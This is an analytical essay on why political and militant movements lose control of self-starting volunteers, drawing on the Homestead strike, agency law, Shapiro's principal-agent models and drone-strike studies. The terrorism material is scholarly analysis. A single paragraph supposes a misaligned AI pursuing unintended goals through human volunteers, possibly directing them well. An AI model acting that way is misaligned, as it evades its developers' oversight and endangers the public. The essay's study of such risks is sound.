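# Loss of strategic control when movements rely on self-starting volunteers

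## Leaders, volunteers and strategic control

Many political and religious movements depend partly on self-starting volunteers, people who act for a cause on their own initiative, without recruitment or instruction from its leaders. Leaders gain help that they did not have to find, train or pay for, but they give up much of their strategic control, the power to decide the target, timing, level of force and public attribution of what people do for the cause.

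The American labour movement faced this problem early. In the summer of 1892 the Carnegie steel company locked its workers out of the mill at Homestead, Pennsylvania, to break their union. On 6 July the workers fought off guards hired from the Pinkerton detective agency, and public opinion at first favoured them, according to *The Homestead Lockout* in the textbook The American Promise. On 23 July Alexander Berkman, a Russian-born anarchist from New York with no tie to the union, walked into the Pittsburgh office of Henry Clay Frick, the manager Andrew Carnegie had left in charge, and shot and stabbed him. Frick survived. A historian told WESA, a Pittsburgh radio station, that Berkman believed killing Frick would help the workers win a decisive victory.

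In *Prison Memoirs of an Anarchist*, Berkman (1912) recalls seeking out one of those workers in jail, a Homestead man awaiting trial, and beginning to explain that he had done it "for you, for your people". The man cut him off. He said that the steelworkers did not believe in killing and would have nothing to do with anarchists, that this sort of talk would only harm them, and that the affair was none of Berkman's business. Berkman published the scene twenty years later, so the wording is surely inexact, but it reflects badly enough on him that he had little reason to invent it.

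The union denounced the attack, and so did the American Federation of Labor, but opinion still turned against the workers. Hugh O'Donnell, who led the union, later wrote that Berkman's bullet "went straight through the heart of the Homestead strike". O'Donnell was a defeated leader and probably overstated the effect, because the governor had ordered eight thousand National Guardsmen to the town before Berkman fired, and their presence let Frick reopen the mill with strikebreakers. ExplorePAHistory's *Alexander Berkmann Pointing a Gun at Henry Frick* puts the effect on Homestead at "little if any", and neither account credits Berkman with helping the strike.

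### Directed, enabled and inspired action

Much of the later writing about this problem concerns two jihadist organisations, al-Qaeda and the Islamic State. Al-Qaeda carried out the attacks of 11 September 2001 on the United States. Osama bin Laden led it until US forces killed him in Abbottabad, Pakistan, in 2011. The Islamic State grew out of al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq, broke with al-Qaeda, and ruled parts of Syria and Iraq as a self-declared caliphate from 2014 until it lost that territory.

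British police classify attacks by how much a terrorist group contributes. In directed attacks, leaders give the order. ProtectUK's *What is a directed or enabled terrorist attack?*, a police guidance page, gives 11 September as the standard example, in which the group trained, funded and supplied the attackers. In enabled attacks, leaders or their associates help from a distance, usually with guidance on targets or methods, but the attacker makes the final choice of both. Junaid Hussein, a British member of the Islamic State, reportedly worked this way from Syria until his death in 2015. In inspired attacks, the group supplies only the motive. ProtectUK calls these attackers "self-initiated terrorists" and, in an assessment from about 2022, rated them the predominant terrorist threat to the United Kingdom.

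Real cases do not always fit one of these categories. *The Threat to the United States from the Islamic State's Virtual Entrepreneurs* quotes an FBI official who described "a hybrid between directed and enabled", in which someone overseas motivates a sympathiser, offers a choice of targets and leaves the rest to him. *With a Little Help from my Friends* criticises the phrase "lone actor" for covering both people who had only read the propaganda and single attackers who had the group's guidance. Sometimes the extent of outside direction is never established. ProtectUK still describes it as unclear for the London bombings of 2005. Any count of "inspired" attacks therefore probably includes some that had help, and conclusions about how much control leaders lost should allow for that.

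An affiliate is an organised group that has joined a movement under its own commanders. Directed, enabled and inspired are labels for acts, whereas an affiliate is a kind of actor, and its acts can carry any of the three labels. When a regional branch plans an attack without asking the centre, the branch's commander has directed it and the centre has not. The centre can at least write to its affiliates' commanders, as bin Laden often did. *Letters from Abbottabad*, a Combating Terrorism Center study of seventeen declassified documents from his last hiding place, mainly describes his frustration with the regional groups and his apparent inability to control them. Because this evidence concerns commanders who received his letters, not all of his complaints can be read as complaints about self-starting volunteers, who received none. Still, a leader who could not restrain men he corresponded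 with had little hope of restraining volunteers he had no contact with.

### Principals, agents and agency cost

The usual terms for one party acting on behalf of another come from law and economics. The principal is the party whose goals the work should serve, and the agent is the party who does the work. Common examples are owner and manager, patient and surgeon, and client and lawyer.

DeMott's *Ratification* describes an ordinary American case of the last kind. A man injured in a car accident had a lawyer sue the other driver. The lawyer settled with the driver's insurer for $25,000 without his client's authority, cashed the cheque and ran off with the money. Agency cost is what the principal loses because the agent wants, knows or does something different. The state bar's client protection fund reimbursed the $25,000, but the insurer argued that by keeping this payment the client had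 accepted the settlement, and the court would not decide the point without more facts.

A client can lose out even if his lawyer doesn't steal from him. If the lawyer settles early because he dislikes trials, the client loses through a preference gap, a difference between what the principal wants done and what the agent wants to do. If the lawyer wants exactly what his client wants but hasn't heard that the client needs a second operation, the client loses through an information gap. In a movement, the information that matters most is about the political effect of an act. Both gaps existed between Berkman and the workers. He wanted a general uprising, while they wanted their jobs and their contract back. He also misread the town. Homestead had welcomed the state militia with a brass band, a sign that it was not about to revolt.

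Jacob Shapiro's book *The Terrorist's Dilemma*, which Marone (2014) reviews, applies this model to clandestine groups. These groups also face a security-control trade-off, because every instruction or check that improves control raises the risk of discovery.

### The four parts of strategic control

A leader can lose one part of strategic control and keep another, as Berkman's attack shows, so it helps to consider each part separately.

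Berkman and the workers largely agreed on the target, and the steelworker in Berkman's memoir thought Frick deserved to die. The timing was a bigger problem. Berkman shot Frick seventeen days after the fight with the Pinkertons, while the union was still trying to hold public sympathy, and the news broke on the afternoon of O'Donnell's preliminary hearing in the county court. The level of force also undermined the union's argument that the workers were only protecting their rights and defending their homes, because Frick was shot at his desk across the river.

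Attribution concerns whom the public holds responsible. When word of the attack got out, people in Pittsburgh first wanted to know whether a Homestead man had done it. Labour's sympathisers were greatly relieved to hear that the gunman was an anarchist from elsewhere, but the incident still tied anarchism to trade unionism in the public mind.

Attribution, the last part, differs from the other three because it stays open for days or years after the act. Target, timing and force are fixed once the act is over, so a leader who had no say in them beforehand never gets one. A leader who knew nothing of an attack can still claim or disown it, though even a general with perfectly obedient troops cannot choose what newspapers print about them.

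### Whether a self-starter is an agent

Nobody at Homestead delegated anything to Berkman, which raises the question of whether the vocabulary of principals and agents fits him at all.

This case does not meet the legal definition of agency, because the union had neither assented to anything nor controlled anything. Kleinberger (2011), in *Introductory Concepts in the Law of Agency*, lists four elements: mutual consent, an agent, a principal on whose behalf the agent undertakes to act, and the principal's control. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a digest of American common law on which judges often rely, likewise requires that both sides show their assent and that the agent act subject to the principal's control.

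In April 2026, police in San Francisco arrested a 20-year-old man on suspicion of throwing a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, condemned the attack. According to the group's statement, reported in The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026), the man had joined its public chat server about two years earlier, posted 34 messages and had no other involvement. An earlier update on The Decoder's page had described him as a likely follower of PauseAI. Duffy (2026) points out in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* that anyone can join the server. The sociologist Doug McAdam told Duffy that it is "not unusual" for movements like this one to produce a radical flank, a part that uses more extreme methods than the rest.

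He is still only accused of the attack. By July, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), a judge had set a date for his preliminary hearing, and his lawyer has said that he was in a mental health crisis. Whatever a court decides, PauseAI's only control over him was the power to remove him from a chat room. A moderator had warned him that he would be banned if he called for violence, and he was banned after the attack.

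Unlike O'Donnell or PauseAI, a leader who publicly calls on all sympathisers to strike has shown assent. DeMott notes that a principal's consent can be general enough to cover everything an agent does on the principal's behalf, without separate approval for each deal. A volunteer who answers the call could therefore say, with some justification, that he was doing what the leader wished. The leader still lacks control, however, as the rule on revoking authority shows. Under the Restatement, a principal may revoke an agent's authority at any time, but the revocation takes effect only when the agent has notice of it. A leader cannot notify people whose names he does not know. He can broadcast a retraction and hope that everyone who heard the call also hears the retraction and believes it.

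Economists use "agent" more loosely than lawyers do, and their sense is somewhat useful here. The preference gap, the information gap and the resulting losses exist with or without a contract, but nearly all the usual remedies are missing. An employer who fears agency costs can choose agents carefully, watch them, withhold their pay, dismiss them, or do the job himself. O'Donnell could do none of this. He could not even delegate less, since he had delegated nothing. It seems best to treat the self-starting volunteer as an agent when counting the leader's losses and as an outsider when asking what the leader can do about them beforehand.

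### Ratification and silence

Ratification means accepting as one's own, after the fact, an act one did not order. DeMott explains that if the principal assents to an unauthorized act, it binds the principal exactly as if the authority had existed all along. The two need not have had any earlier relationship. In *Ramsay v. Miller*, a New York ruling of 1911, the judges held that a person may ratify the act of "no agent at all", provided that the actor claimed to be acting for him. So a leader who ratifies a volunteer's act can become its principal even if the volunteer was not an agent at the time.

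The legal standard for ratification is fairly strict. The Ninth Circuit's federal jury instruction, *Ratification*, requires a conscious decision to approve, made with full knowledge of the relevant events. DeMott adds that the approval must specify the conduct, so general sympathy for the struggle would not be enough.

She also compares the power to ratify to a financial option, because the principal can wait to see how the deal turns out before deciding whether to adopt it. Commercial law limits this advantage because it is unfair to the other party. German law, for instance, lets the other party demand an answer and treats two weeks without a reply as a refusal. The leader of a movement faces no such deadline and can watch the public reaction to a volunteer's act before praising or disavowing it.

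Waiting is also risky, because people draw conclusions from silence. Lawyers have disagreed about which conclusion is right. One draft of the Principles of European Contract Law, a model code, treated a failure to reply as ratification, but a later version reversed the rule. According to DeMott, a principal who merely says nothing has generally not consented. Consent can fairly be inferred when the principal keeps the benefit of the act, or when past dealings have taught others to expect an objection. The Restatement's commentary, which a Texas court quotes in *Panamerican Operating, Inc. v. Maud Smith Estate*, gives a broader test, under which silence counts as assent if a reasonable person would have spoken up.

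American courts have had to decide how far this applies to political organisations. Georgia's highest court once held that leaders of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, had affirmed an act done in their name because they never repudiated it. Dissenting justices at the U.S. Supreme Court argued that a national association should be liable for a local branch's conduct only if it had specifically authorised or ratified that conduct. In 1982, in a case about a boycott in Mississippi, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the NAACP could not be liable for violence without a finding of authority or ratification, because a looser standard would burden freedom of political association. In *Tsilimos v. NAACP*, a Georgia court therefore called the older holding "no longer tenable".

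Newspapers and voters are under no such restriction. The Nation's editorial *Berkman Shoots Frick* found no reason to think the Homestead men were directly connected with the shooting, but it still held the strike's leaders "morally responsible" because they had never expressed regret for the earlier attack on the Pinkertons. The magazine was hostile to the union and might have found some other reason to blame its leaders. But the reason it gave was their silence about a different attack, and the union's denunciation of Berkman could not make up for that.

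A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would not accept. If such an AI had to rely on human volunteers, it might have the same difficulty, or it might be able to direct them better than O'Donnell could direct Berkman.

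## Why leaders lose control of people who act for them

Homestead's union leaders had never met Berkman, so it is unsurprising that they failed to control him. Many leaders of clandestine groups also fail to control their members, even though they pick them, train them and can punish them. Jacob Shapiro, a political scientist at Princeton University, tried to explain why in *The Terrorist's Dilemma* (2013). His explanation concerns organised groups, but it also shows fairly precisely what leaders lack when strangers act for them.

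The book draws partly on 108 memoirs by members of 40 groups active since 1880. According to Marone, Shapiro argued that the memoirs probably understate the trouble inside these groups, since people looking back on a struggle tend to leave out its quarrels and paperwork. That sounds right for members who stayed loyal, but someone who left after a quarrel might well dwell on it.

### Where the two gaps come from

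Members of a secret group rarely want exactly what its leaders want. Shapiro (2008), in *Bureaucracy and Control in Terrorist Organizations*, traces part of this gap to recruitment. A group needs people who are good at violence, and such people often favour more of it than the leaders find useful. Lenin complained about this repeatedly. The Provisional IRA, the main republican armed group in Northern Ireland, had the same trouble with the combat specialists in its Active Service Units, who pressed for attacks when the organisation wanted fewer. On the other side of that conflict, a former bomb-maker for the Ulster Volunteer Force told Shapiro that its leaders left "some very heinous and counterproductive activities" unpunished because they needed their members' loyalty.

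Life underground makes control harder because people in a cell see few outsiders, grow very close to one another and can come to value action for its own sake. Shapiro finds this pattern among Russia's Socialist Revolutionaries in the early 1900s, the Malaysian communists of the early 1950s and Italy's Red Brigades.

People who act for a movement also know less about politics than its leaders do. During the Islamist revolt in Syria from 1979 to 1982, local cells repeatedly carried out attacks that the leaders abroad opposed because they understood the wider political situation better. But the information gap doesn't always make local members more violent than their leaders. Leaders of the Palestinian group Hamas living in Amman once authorised attacks while its political leaders in Gaza, much closer to the consequences, wanted to lie low.

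People who share a goal and have the same facts can still disagree about what to do. In 1999 the head of Jemaah Islamiyah, an Indonesian jihadist group, ordered one of his regional commands to send fighters to the island of Ambon, where Christians and Muslims were killing each other. Members of the command resisted for several months. They knew as much about the fighting as he did, but they saw it as a political conflict between native Ambonese and recent migrants that did not concern them. A leader can fix a lack of information by passing on what he knows, but in a case like this he has to persuade his followers or force them.

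### The security-control trade-off

Every way of narrowing these gaps involves a trade-off between security and control. Orders, checks and punishments all create sources of information for the police, such as a courier, a meeting, a written report or a resentful ex-member who may change sides.

In 2005 senior figures in al-Qaeda in Iraq wrote to the leader of a cell in Ramadi that was killing too freely. They told him to stop killing anyone except spies, soldiers and police, because otherwise "people will start fighting us in the streets", and summoned him to a meeting two days later. The letter is now in a US Defense Department database of captured documents. Anyone who intercepted it before the meeting would have known when a commander would be travelling.

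Given this risk, such groups produce a surprising amount of paperwork. Al-Qaeda units in Africa filed detailed expense reports in the early 1990s, and some leaders of Jemaah Islamiyah made members account for their travel costs. Shapiro thinks the forms catch cheats and also teach members what their superiors care about.

Marone presents the Provisional IRA as a difficult case for Shapiro's trade-off between security and control. Between 1976 and 1979 the group moved its military operations into small cells, set up an internal security squad, trained members to resist interrogation and created a separate Northern command. By Shapiro's account, it became more secure without losing much control. Shapiro answers that the IRA had adopted new "organizational technology", which terrorist groups seldom manage to do. Marone finds this answer too brief and wonders whether the trade-off is less rigid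 than Shapiro suggests.

He is probably right. The trade-off seems to hold for a given way of organising, and a group that organises itself better can improve both sides of it at once. But all the IRA's improvements depended on knowing who its members were, so none would have helped with a sympathiser it had never heard of.

### Shapiro's two-target model

The book also contains a mathematical model of the trade-off, which Shapiro (2013) works through in full in *Models of Terrorist Organization*. In the model, a leader and an operative are to carry out two attacks, one after the other, each with two possible targets. One target serves the group's political goals better, and the leader always knows which. The operative forms her own opinion, which is wrong with probability ρ (rho). Shapiro lets ρ run from zero to one half, where the operative's judgement is no better than a coin toss. Neither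 knows in advance what the other thinks.

Before each attack the leader can send a message naming the target. Sending it exposes him to an extra danger, c, such as the police intercepting the courier. The operative then attacks whichever target she likes. Afterwards the leader can punish her, which harms him by s and her by r, and replace her. The replacement is more likely to agree with him, because the punishment shows potential recruits what he wants and those who dislike it stay away. Shapiro writes ρ₂ for the replacement's smaller chance of being wrong.

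The leader gets the target he wants in the first attack if three conditions hold. The operative must prefer obeying to being punished. If she values her own favourite target at t, then disobeying gives her t − r. Obeying gives her nothing now, but she keeps her place and can please herself in the second attack, which is worth δt to her. Here δ (delta) is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks as government pressure grows, since under heavy pressure there may be no second attack. So she obeys when

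r ≥ (1 − δ)t.

Suppose an operative's own target is worth 10 to her now. If δ, the weight she gives to later payoffs, is 0.6, the same target is worth 6 to her later, so a punishment of 4 is enough to stop her from pursuing it now. If δ is 0.2, the punishment has to be 8. An operative who expects the police to catch her soon has a low δ, so she has little reason to wait.

The leader's threat to replace disobedient operatives must also be credible, so he must gain from replacing an operative who has disobeyed. He must not gain from replacing one who has obeyed, because an operative who expects to be dismissed either way has no reason to obey.

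Finally, the message has to be worth its risk. Writing V for the value to the leader of an attack on the right target, Shapiro's condition is

c ≤ ρ(s + V(1 − δ(1 − ρ₂))).

The whole right-hand side is multiplied by ρ because a message only makes a difference when the operative would otherwise have chosen wrongly. In that case, the message secures the first attack, worth V, and spares the leader the cost s of punishing her. But he also keeps an operative who privately disagrees with him and will follow her own opinion next time, whereas a replacement would probably have got the second attack right.

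When the message isn't worth the risk, or no punishment is severe enough, the leader stays silent and replaces operatives who choose badly, an outcome Shapiro calls "Trust but Punish". When replacing people isn't worthwhile even if they choose badly, the outcome is "Independent Agents", in which the leader never gives instructions and the operative attacks what she likes without being replaced. Shapiro compares this hands-off management with "leaderless resistance", a strategy that the American white supremacist Louis Beam promoted in 1992, in which leaders supply an ideology and have no other dealings with the people who act on it.

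The model is limited because it makes the leader right by definition. Shapiro also says he does little to work out which outcome people would settle on when several are possible. Even when all three conditions are met, in one possible outcome the leader stays silent because the operative would take any message as a sign that they disagree. Still, it is plausible that leaders can keep control as long as disagreement is modest and communicating and punishing are fairly easy, and this basic result holds in his other versions of the model.

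### A simplified illustration

A simplified version of Shapiro's model, with one attack and no punishment, illustrates the leader's choice, though it leaves out most of the original. An attack on the right target is worth 1 to the leader, and an attack on the wrong one is worth −L, through lost sympathy for instance. If he contacts the operative, she is certain to choose the right target, but with probability q the contact exposes the plan and no attack happens, which is worth 0.

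Without contact he can expect (1 − ρ) − ρL, which is the same as 1 − ρ(1 + L). With contact he can expect 1 − q. So contact pays when

q < ρ(1 + L).

Suppose the operative picks the wrong target three times in ten (ρ = 0.3), and a wrong target does as much harm as a right one does good (L = 1). Staying silent is then worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Contacting the operative is better as long as the chance of exposure is below 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, so this leader should make contact even if the plan has a 50% chance of being exposed.

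If a wrong target does four times as much harm as a right one does good, then L = 4 and the limit becomes 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. A probability can't exceed 1, so contact is better than silence whatever the risk. This is because silence now has an expected value of 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5. The leader expects to lose by the attack, even though the operative will probably choose the right target, so he would be better off if the police stopped her.

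A leader in that position needs a way to call off the operation more than he needs a better message about targets. He can tell a member of his group to stay at home, but he can't stop a self-starter, so he takes a loss of 0.5 on her and on each one who follows. He breaks even when ρ, the chance that a volunteer is wrong, equals 1/(1 + L). If L = 4, strangers' help is worth having only if they are wrong less than one time in five.

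The illustration makes contact look better than it may be, because it assumes that exposure loses the leader only the plan. Exposure may also lead the police to him. If that adds a loss of K, the condition becomes q(1 + K) < ρ(1 + L). With K and L both at 4, contact is worthwhile only when the chance of exposure is below 0.3, and with K = 4 and L = 1 the limit is 0.12. A hunted leader may therefore stay silent even when he expects the attack to hurt his cause, because speaking up would hurt him more.

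### The case for letting helpers decide

All this assumes that the leader knows best. Shapiro points out that economists writing about delegation usually assume the opposite. In their models, the boss hands over the decision because the subordinate knows more. He defends his own assumption by arguing that people in hiding get a poor picture of the political effects of what they do. This is a fair point about politics, but a volunteer knows things about her own town and her own abilities that a distant leader could not.

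A common way to model the benefit of delegating is to put all possible acts on a line and let the leader's loss be the square of the distance between the act he gets and the act he would have wanted had he known the local facts. If he decides without knowing those facts, the best he can do is order the act that suits an average place, and his expected loss is the variance of local conditions, a measure of how much places differ. If he leaves the decision to a helper who knows the local facts, she shifts the act by the gap between her preferences and his, b, and his loss is b². So he should delegate as long as b² is smaller than the variance.

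If that variance is 4, the leader's average loss from guessing is 4. Delegating to a helper with a gap of 1 reduces the loss to 1. With a gap of 2 the loss is 4, the same as guessing, and with a gap of 3 it is 9. Her local knowledge is equally useful in each case, but the loss from her preferences grows with the square of the gap, so the case for delegating weakens quickly as their aims diverge.

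A leader who inspires strangers gets many helpers, each with a different gap, b, between how violent they are and how violent he wants them to be. His expected loss is the average of b², which equals the square of the average gap plus the variance of the gaps. Suppose five volunteers have gaps of −3, −1, 0, 1 and 3, where a negative gap means the volunteer is more restrained than the leader would like. Their average gap is zero, but their average squared gap is 20/5 = 4, the same as if all five were too violent by 2. Five operatives who were each too violent by 1 would give him an average loss of only 1.

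So a movement can share its leader's views on the whole and still do him a great deal of harm. A speech that moves everyone's opinion by the same amount changes the average and leaves the spread as it was. To reduce the spread he would have to turn some people away. In the example the two outermost volunteers account for 18 of the 20 points of loss, and if the restrained ones tend to stay at home, which seems likely, the average drifts towards violence as well. (The unilateralist's curse, the tendency of the least cautious member of a group to act for everyone, is a close relative of this problem.)

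The squared loss is a convention, and nobody has measured these gaps. The general point requires only that doubling a deviation more than doubles the harm, which is easy to believe for political violence.

### Choosing, instructing, watching and punishing

The leader of an organised group has four ways to keep these losses down, and with self-starters he has almost none of them.

A leader can choose the people he recruits, which lowers ρ in the two-target model and the spread of gaps in the delegation model. Leaders don't always choose well. According to Shapiro, Jemaah Islamiyah filled out its paramilitary units with career criminals, which led to excessive violence and crime. But it could have turned those men down. Self-starters choose themselves, and presumably those who come forward are the ones who most want to act.

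A leader can also instruct people he knows. He can broadcast general advice to self-starters, but he can't discuss a particular plan with someone he doesn't know, and his advice has to suit everybody who might be listening. The cell leader in Ramadi got a letter about killings he was responsible for and an order to come and explain himself, neither of which a leader could deliver by broadcast.

Watching self-starters is even harder, because a leader usually learns of their plans when the public does. In Shapiro's model the leader also sees the operative's choice only after the attack, but he can use what he learned when the second attack comes. A self-starter who has died or gone to prison will not make a second attack, and the leader can infer little from her choice about what the next stranger will do.

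The leader's remaining means of control is punishment. In the model, the operative obeys because the leader can hurt her and remove her from the group, but he can do neither to a self-starter. A self-starter gets t from following her own preference now and δt from following it again later, whatever the leader thinks, while obeying would give her only δt. She therefore does better by ignoring him, whatever the values of t and δ, unless she agrees with him or cares about his approval for its own sake. Many volunteers probably do care about his approval, and this may be his only hold over them. The threat of punishment can be weak even against real members, since operatives can threaten their leaders in turn.

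Relying on self-starters protects the leader, because someone who has never met him or any of his associates cannot lead the police to them. Self-starters are at one extreme of the trade-off between security and control, where their capture poses almost no risk to the leader but he has almost no say in what they do.

### Testing the theory on militant groups

If leaders restrain their members, violence should become less selective when leaders are weak. Max Abrahms and Philip Potter, two American political scientists, tested this. In *Why Groups Use Terrorism*, Abrahms (2015) explains that they ran the test because he wondered why so many groups attack civilians. Several studies, including his own, had found that these groups are less likely to win concessions from governments than groups that attack soldiers. He argues that low-ranking members often make the decision. They may hope to rise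 by committing atrocities, they have fewer resources and so choose easier targets, and they tend to have less experience than their leaders of what indiscriminate violence does to a cause.

In *Explaining Terrorism*, published in International Organization, Abrahms and Potter compared militant organisations in the Middle East and North Africa and found that those without centralised leadership were more prone to attack civilians. Stam and Potter presented an earlier version of the research, *Explaining Violence Against Civilians* (2013), at a talk. It covered over a hundred organisations, and also found civilian targeting just as common where leaders could not easily get tactical instructions to the rank and file. This second finding is more relevant to self-starters, because the leaders of these groups know what they want but can't easily pass it on.

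This kind of comparison can mislead because heavy government pressure may both break up a group's leadership and make soldiers harder to attack. Weak leadership and attacks on civilians would then go together even if leaders had no restraining effect. Abrahms and Potter therefore also looked at American drone strikes in the tribal areas along the Afghanistan-Pakistan border, and found that violence there became much less selective after strikes had weakened a group's leadership.

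Their last piece of evidence is the history of the al-Aqsa Martyrs Brigade, a Palestinian group that took up terrorism in the Second Intifada, the uprising that began in 2000. In their account, low-level members had wanted to attack civilians from the start, and did so once pressure on the leaders left them free to. A single case can't establish how common this is, but in this one the desire to attack civilians came before the leadership weakened.

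Abrahms adds that operatives were more inclined to attack civilians the further they travelled from their leaders. Self-starters are about as far from leaders as anyone can be, but other factors linked to distance, such as unfamiliar ground or a lack of military targets within reach, may also explain the pattern.

The effects of drone strikes are hard to measure because governments aim them at groups that are already dangerous. If attacks rise after a strike, the strike may have caused the rise, or the government may have struck because it expected one. *Leadership matters* (Abrahms and Mierau, 2017) avoids this problem by comparing attempts that killed the targeted leader with attempts that failed. If luck mostly decides whether an attempt succeeds, the groups should be alike in other respects. In both places studied, the Afghanistan–Pakistan region and Israel with the West Bank and Gaza,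 groups shifted their violence from military to civilian targets after a successful strike. The best supported of the explanations considered was that the killings had given more power to lower-level members with fewer scruples about civilians.

Rigterink (2020) identified a weakness in this method in *The Wane of Command*. Abrahms and Mierau had treated all the militant groups in the Afghanistan–Pakistan area as one. Their result holds only if the chance of a hit is unrelated to trends in violence over time or differences between groups, and Rigterink found that this chance changed greatly over the years. She built a new dataset of strikes in Pakistan's tribal areas that separates the groups, and compared how each group's attacks changed after a hit on its leader with how they changed after a miss.

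Groups carried out more attacks after a hit than after a miss. The difference was statistically significant in three of the following six months, when it ranged from 47.7% to 70.3%. Attacks on civilian and private targets increased, as did attacks that the group did not publicly claim, as one would expect if operatives were doing things their leaders did not want to be associated with. The effect was stronger in groups that relied more on central control, and hits were also associated with infighting and signs of splintering.

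But attacks on military targets, and attacks that groups claimed, also rose after a hit. Rigterink accepts that this supports a different explanation, in which a group that has lost its leader wants to prove it is still active. The rise in military attacks is also hard to reconcile with Abrahms and Mierau's finding that groups turned from military targets to civilian ones. Rigterink concludes that loss of control explains the whole pattern better than its rivals do, which is a reasonable judgement on her evidence, but loss of control doesn't explain every result. Other researchers have found that drone strikes reduced violence within the tribal areas, whereas her figures count a group's attacks worldwide.

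Her study also cites more direct evidence of the security-control trade-off. In interview-based work, the political scientist Asfandyar Mir found that, to hide from drones, militant leaders in the tribal areas gave up communication devices, stopped going to meetings and lost touch with their operatives for months. If so, the campaign reduced control even when the missiles missed, and comparing hits with misses captures only the additional loss of control when a leader dies.

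### Whether leaders restrain attacks on civilians or order them

The theory depends on leaders being more restrained than the people who act for them, and critics have attacked that assumption. Chenoweth, Miller and colleagues (2009), in *What Makes Terrorists Tick*, had already replied to an earlier article in which Abrahms argued that terrorist groups do not behave as strategic actors. They argued that he had gone too far, and that a strategic explanation could account for his puzzles if it considered relations between leaders and their supporters within the group. Leaders may gain support from the people they depend on even when an attack wins no concessions from a government.

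In *Rethinking Terrorism as a Strategy of Provocation*, Klein responds directly to the 2015 study. He thinks that groups attack foreign civilians to provoke a violent reaction, which radicalises moderates and brings in recruits. A group with this aim should pick countries whose leaders have a reason to overreact. Klein treats a weak economy as a sign of this, on the theory that politicians in trouble at home like to distract voters with an aggressive foreign policy. In advanced economies between 1981 and 2011, a weak economy raised the risk of transnational terrorism by 13.8% on average. This fits his theory but is weak evidence for it over others, since a bad economy may also make a country easier to attack or produce more angry young men. The data also don't record who chose the targets.

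Some of Abrahms's own examples also don't fit the idea that civilians die because leaders have lost control. To show that terrorism backfires, he cites the Islamic State's beheading of the journalist James Foley, which led President Obama to step up American air strikes. But the Islamic State announced that it had killed Foley to make the United States stop its operations in Iraq, so the killing looks like a bad policy rather than a loss of control. Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023 is also hard to explain this way, because it was a coordinated operation that killed about 1,000 civilians on its first day.

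A reader who commented on Abrahms's post raised another objection to the argument about promotion, arguing that members who committed atrocities against their leaders' wishes would be more likely to end up dead than to rise through the ranks. This is a good objection, because if atrocities do earn promotion, somebody senior approves of them. The argument can hold only where middle-ranking commanders hand out the rewards and want something different from the top leaders, or where a fighter gains standing among his peers that his leaders have to respect.

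Research on the leaders themselves is also mixed. Doctor, Hunter and Ligon (2024), in *Militant Leadership and Terrorism in Armed Conflict*, studied the backgrounds of militant leaders active between 1989 and 2013 and found that the type of military experience mattered. Their summary for CREST, a British security research centre, *Militant leadership and the severity of terrorism in conflict environments*, reports that when a leader has combat experience, the predicted number of terrorist attacks in a year more than doubles and the predicted number of deaths more than triples. Formal military training goes with fewer deaths. Leaders evidently influence how much terrorism their groups commit, and some increase it.

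*Older and Wiser* (Logan, Crayne and colleagues, 2025), which followed 120 leaders of 77 groups over time, poses a larger problem for Abrahms. He had argued that leaders learn from experience that indiscriminate violence hurts them politically. The study found that groups attacked more often as their leaders spent longer in charge, and that groups under more experienced leaders devoted a larger share of their attacks to soft (poorly protected) targets. The researchers had expected otherwise. Soft targets are not always civilian, and leaders who last a long time may be unusual in other ways, but the result still counts against the idea that leaders grow more careful with experience.

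Some evidence also supports Abrahms. Rigterink cites a study by Katarzyna Jasko and Gary LaFree of more than 1,300 members of radical groups in the United States, in which leaders were less prone to violence than followers. Leaders also seem embarrassed by some attacks. *The Strategic Logic of Credit Claiming* (2016) argues that leaders claim an attack only when they expect to gain politically from it, and so should be more reluctant to claim attacks on civilians than attacks on soldiers. Leaders of the Pakistani Taliban denied attacks that their members had probably carried out, including some after the group had signed a peace agreement. But a denial doesn't settle who gave the order, because a leader who had ordered an unpopular attack would have the same reason to deny it as one who had tried to prevent it.

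Much of this disagreement comes from different comparisons. Doctor, Hunter and Ligon compare groups under one kind of leader with groups under another, while Abrahms and Potter compare leaders with their own followers. Followers can be more brutal than a brutal leader or milder than a mild one, so both sets of findings could be correct. Neither shows that leaders in general are moderates, although bin Laden's letters suggest that he wanted his affiliates to spare more Muslims.

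Strategic control doesn't require a restrained leader. In Shapiro's model, it depends on whether the leader and the operative prefer the same target, not on which target is more violent. A leader who wants civilians dead still loses control if his followers kill the wrong civilians, or kill them while he is negotiating.

### From groups to lone volunteers

None of these studies looked specifically at self-starting volunteers. They analyse organisations, sometimes by year or month, and most of the attackers they cover are members. Applying the results to someone who has only read the propaganda goes beyond the data, and some parts of the theory carry over better than others.

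Lack of resources and experience should matter at least as much for a lone volunteer as for a foot soldier, because she has no one to supply her or tell her how the public reacted to the last attack. She can't hope for promotion, since she belongs to no organisation. She may hope for praise from a leader she admires, perhaps after her death, but that gives the leader some influence over her, because he can decide what to praise.

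Leaders also don't select self-starters as they do members. The operatives in Shapiro's cases wanted more violence than their leaders partly because the leaders had recruited them for their skill at it. A self-starter may be more violent than the leader, incompetent, or mainly interested in a private grievance, so self-starters' preferences probably vary more than members' do. The studies of drone strikes can't confirm this, because they record changes in a group's total attacks, not differences among its attackers.

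Losing control of people is also different from never having had it. When a missile kills a commander, his men have already absorbed years of orders and habits, and they still act as people he trained over the next six months. Rigterink's estimates may therefore understate the effect among people who never had any training. Or they may overstate it, if much of the rise comes from revenge for a man they knew or from rivals competing for his job, since a lone volunteer has neither motive.

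Researchers also rely on databases that link attacks to groups largely through claims of responsibility and news reports. A self-starter's attack may be recorded as the group's work if the group claims it, or left out of the group's record if it doesn't, so a leader's response after an attack affects the evidence of how much control he had before it. A better test would compare the targets of directed, enabled and inspired attacks made in the name of the same movement in the same years, and check them against the aims its leaders had stated beforehand.

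## Unwanted targets and al-Qaeda's objections to indiscriminate attacks

An unwanted target is one that the leader would have vetoed if anyone had asked him in time. Outsiders usually have to guess whether he would have, because a leader whose followers have just killed the wrong people has every reason to say he disapproved all along. Al-Qaeda is an exception because American forces captured many of the letters its senior men wrote over the years, to one another and to the commanders of their affiliates, about people their side should stop killing. These private letters are better evidence than public statements, though the writers no doubt wanted to look wise to their colleagues.

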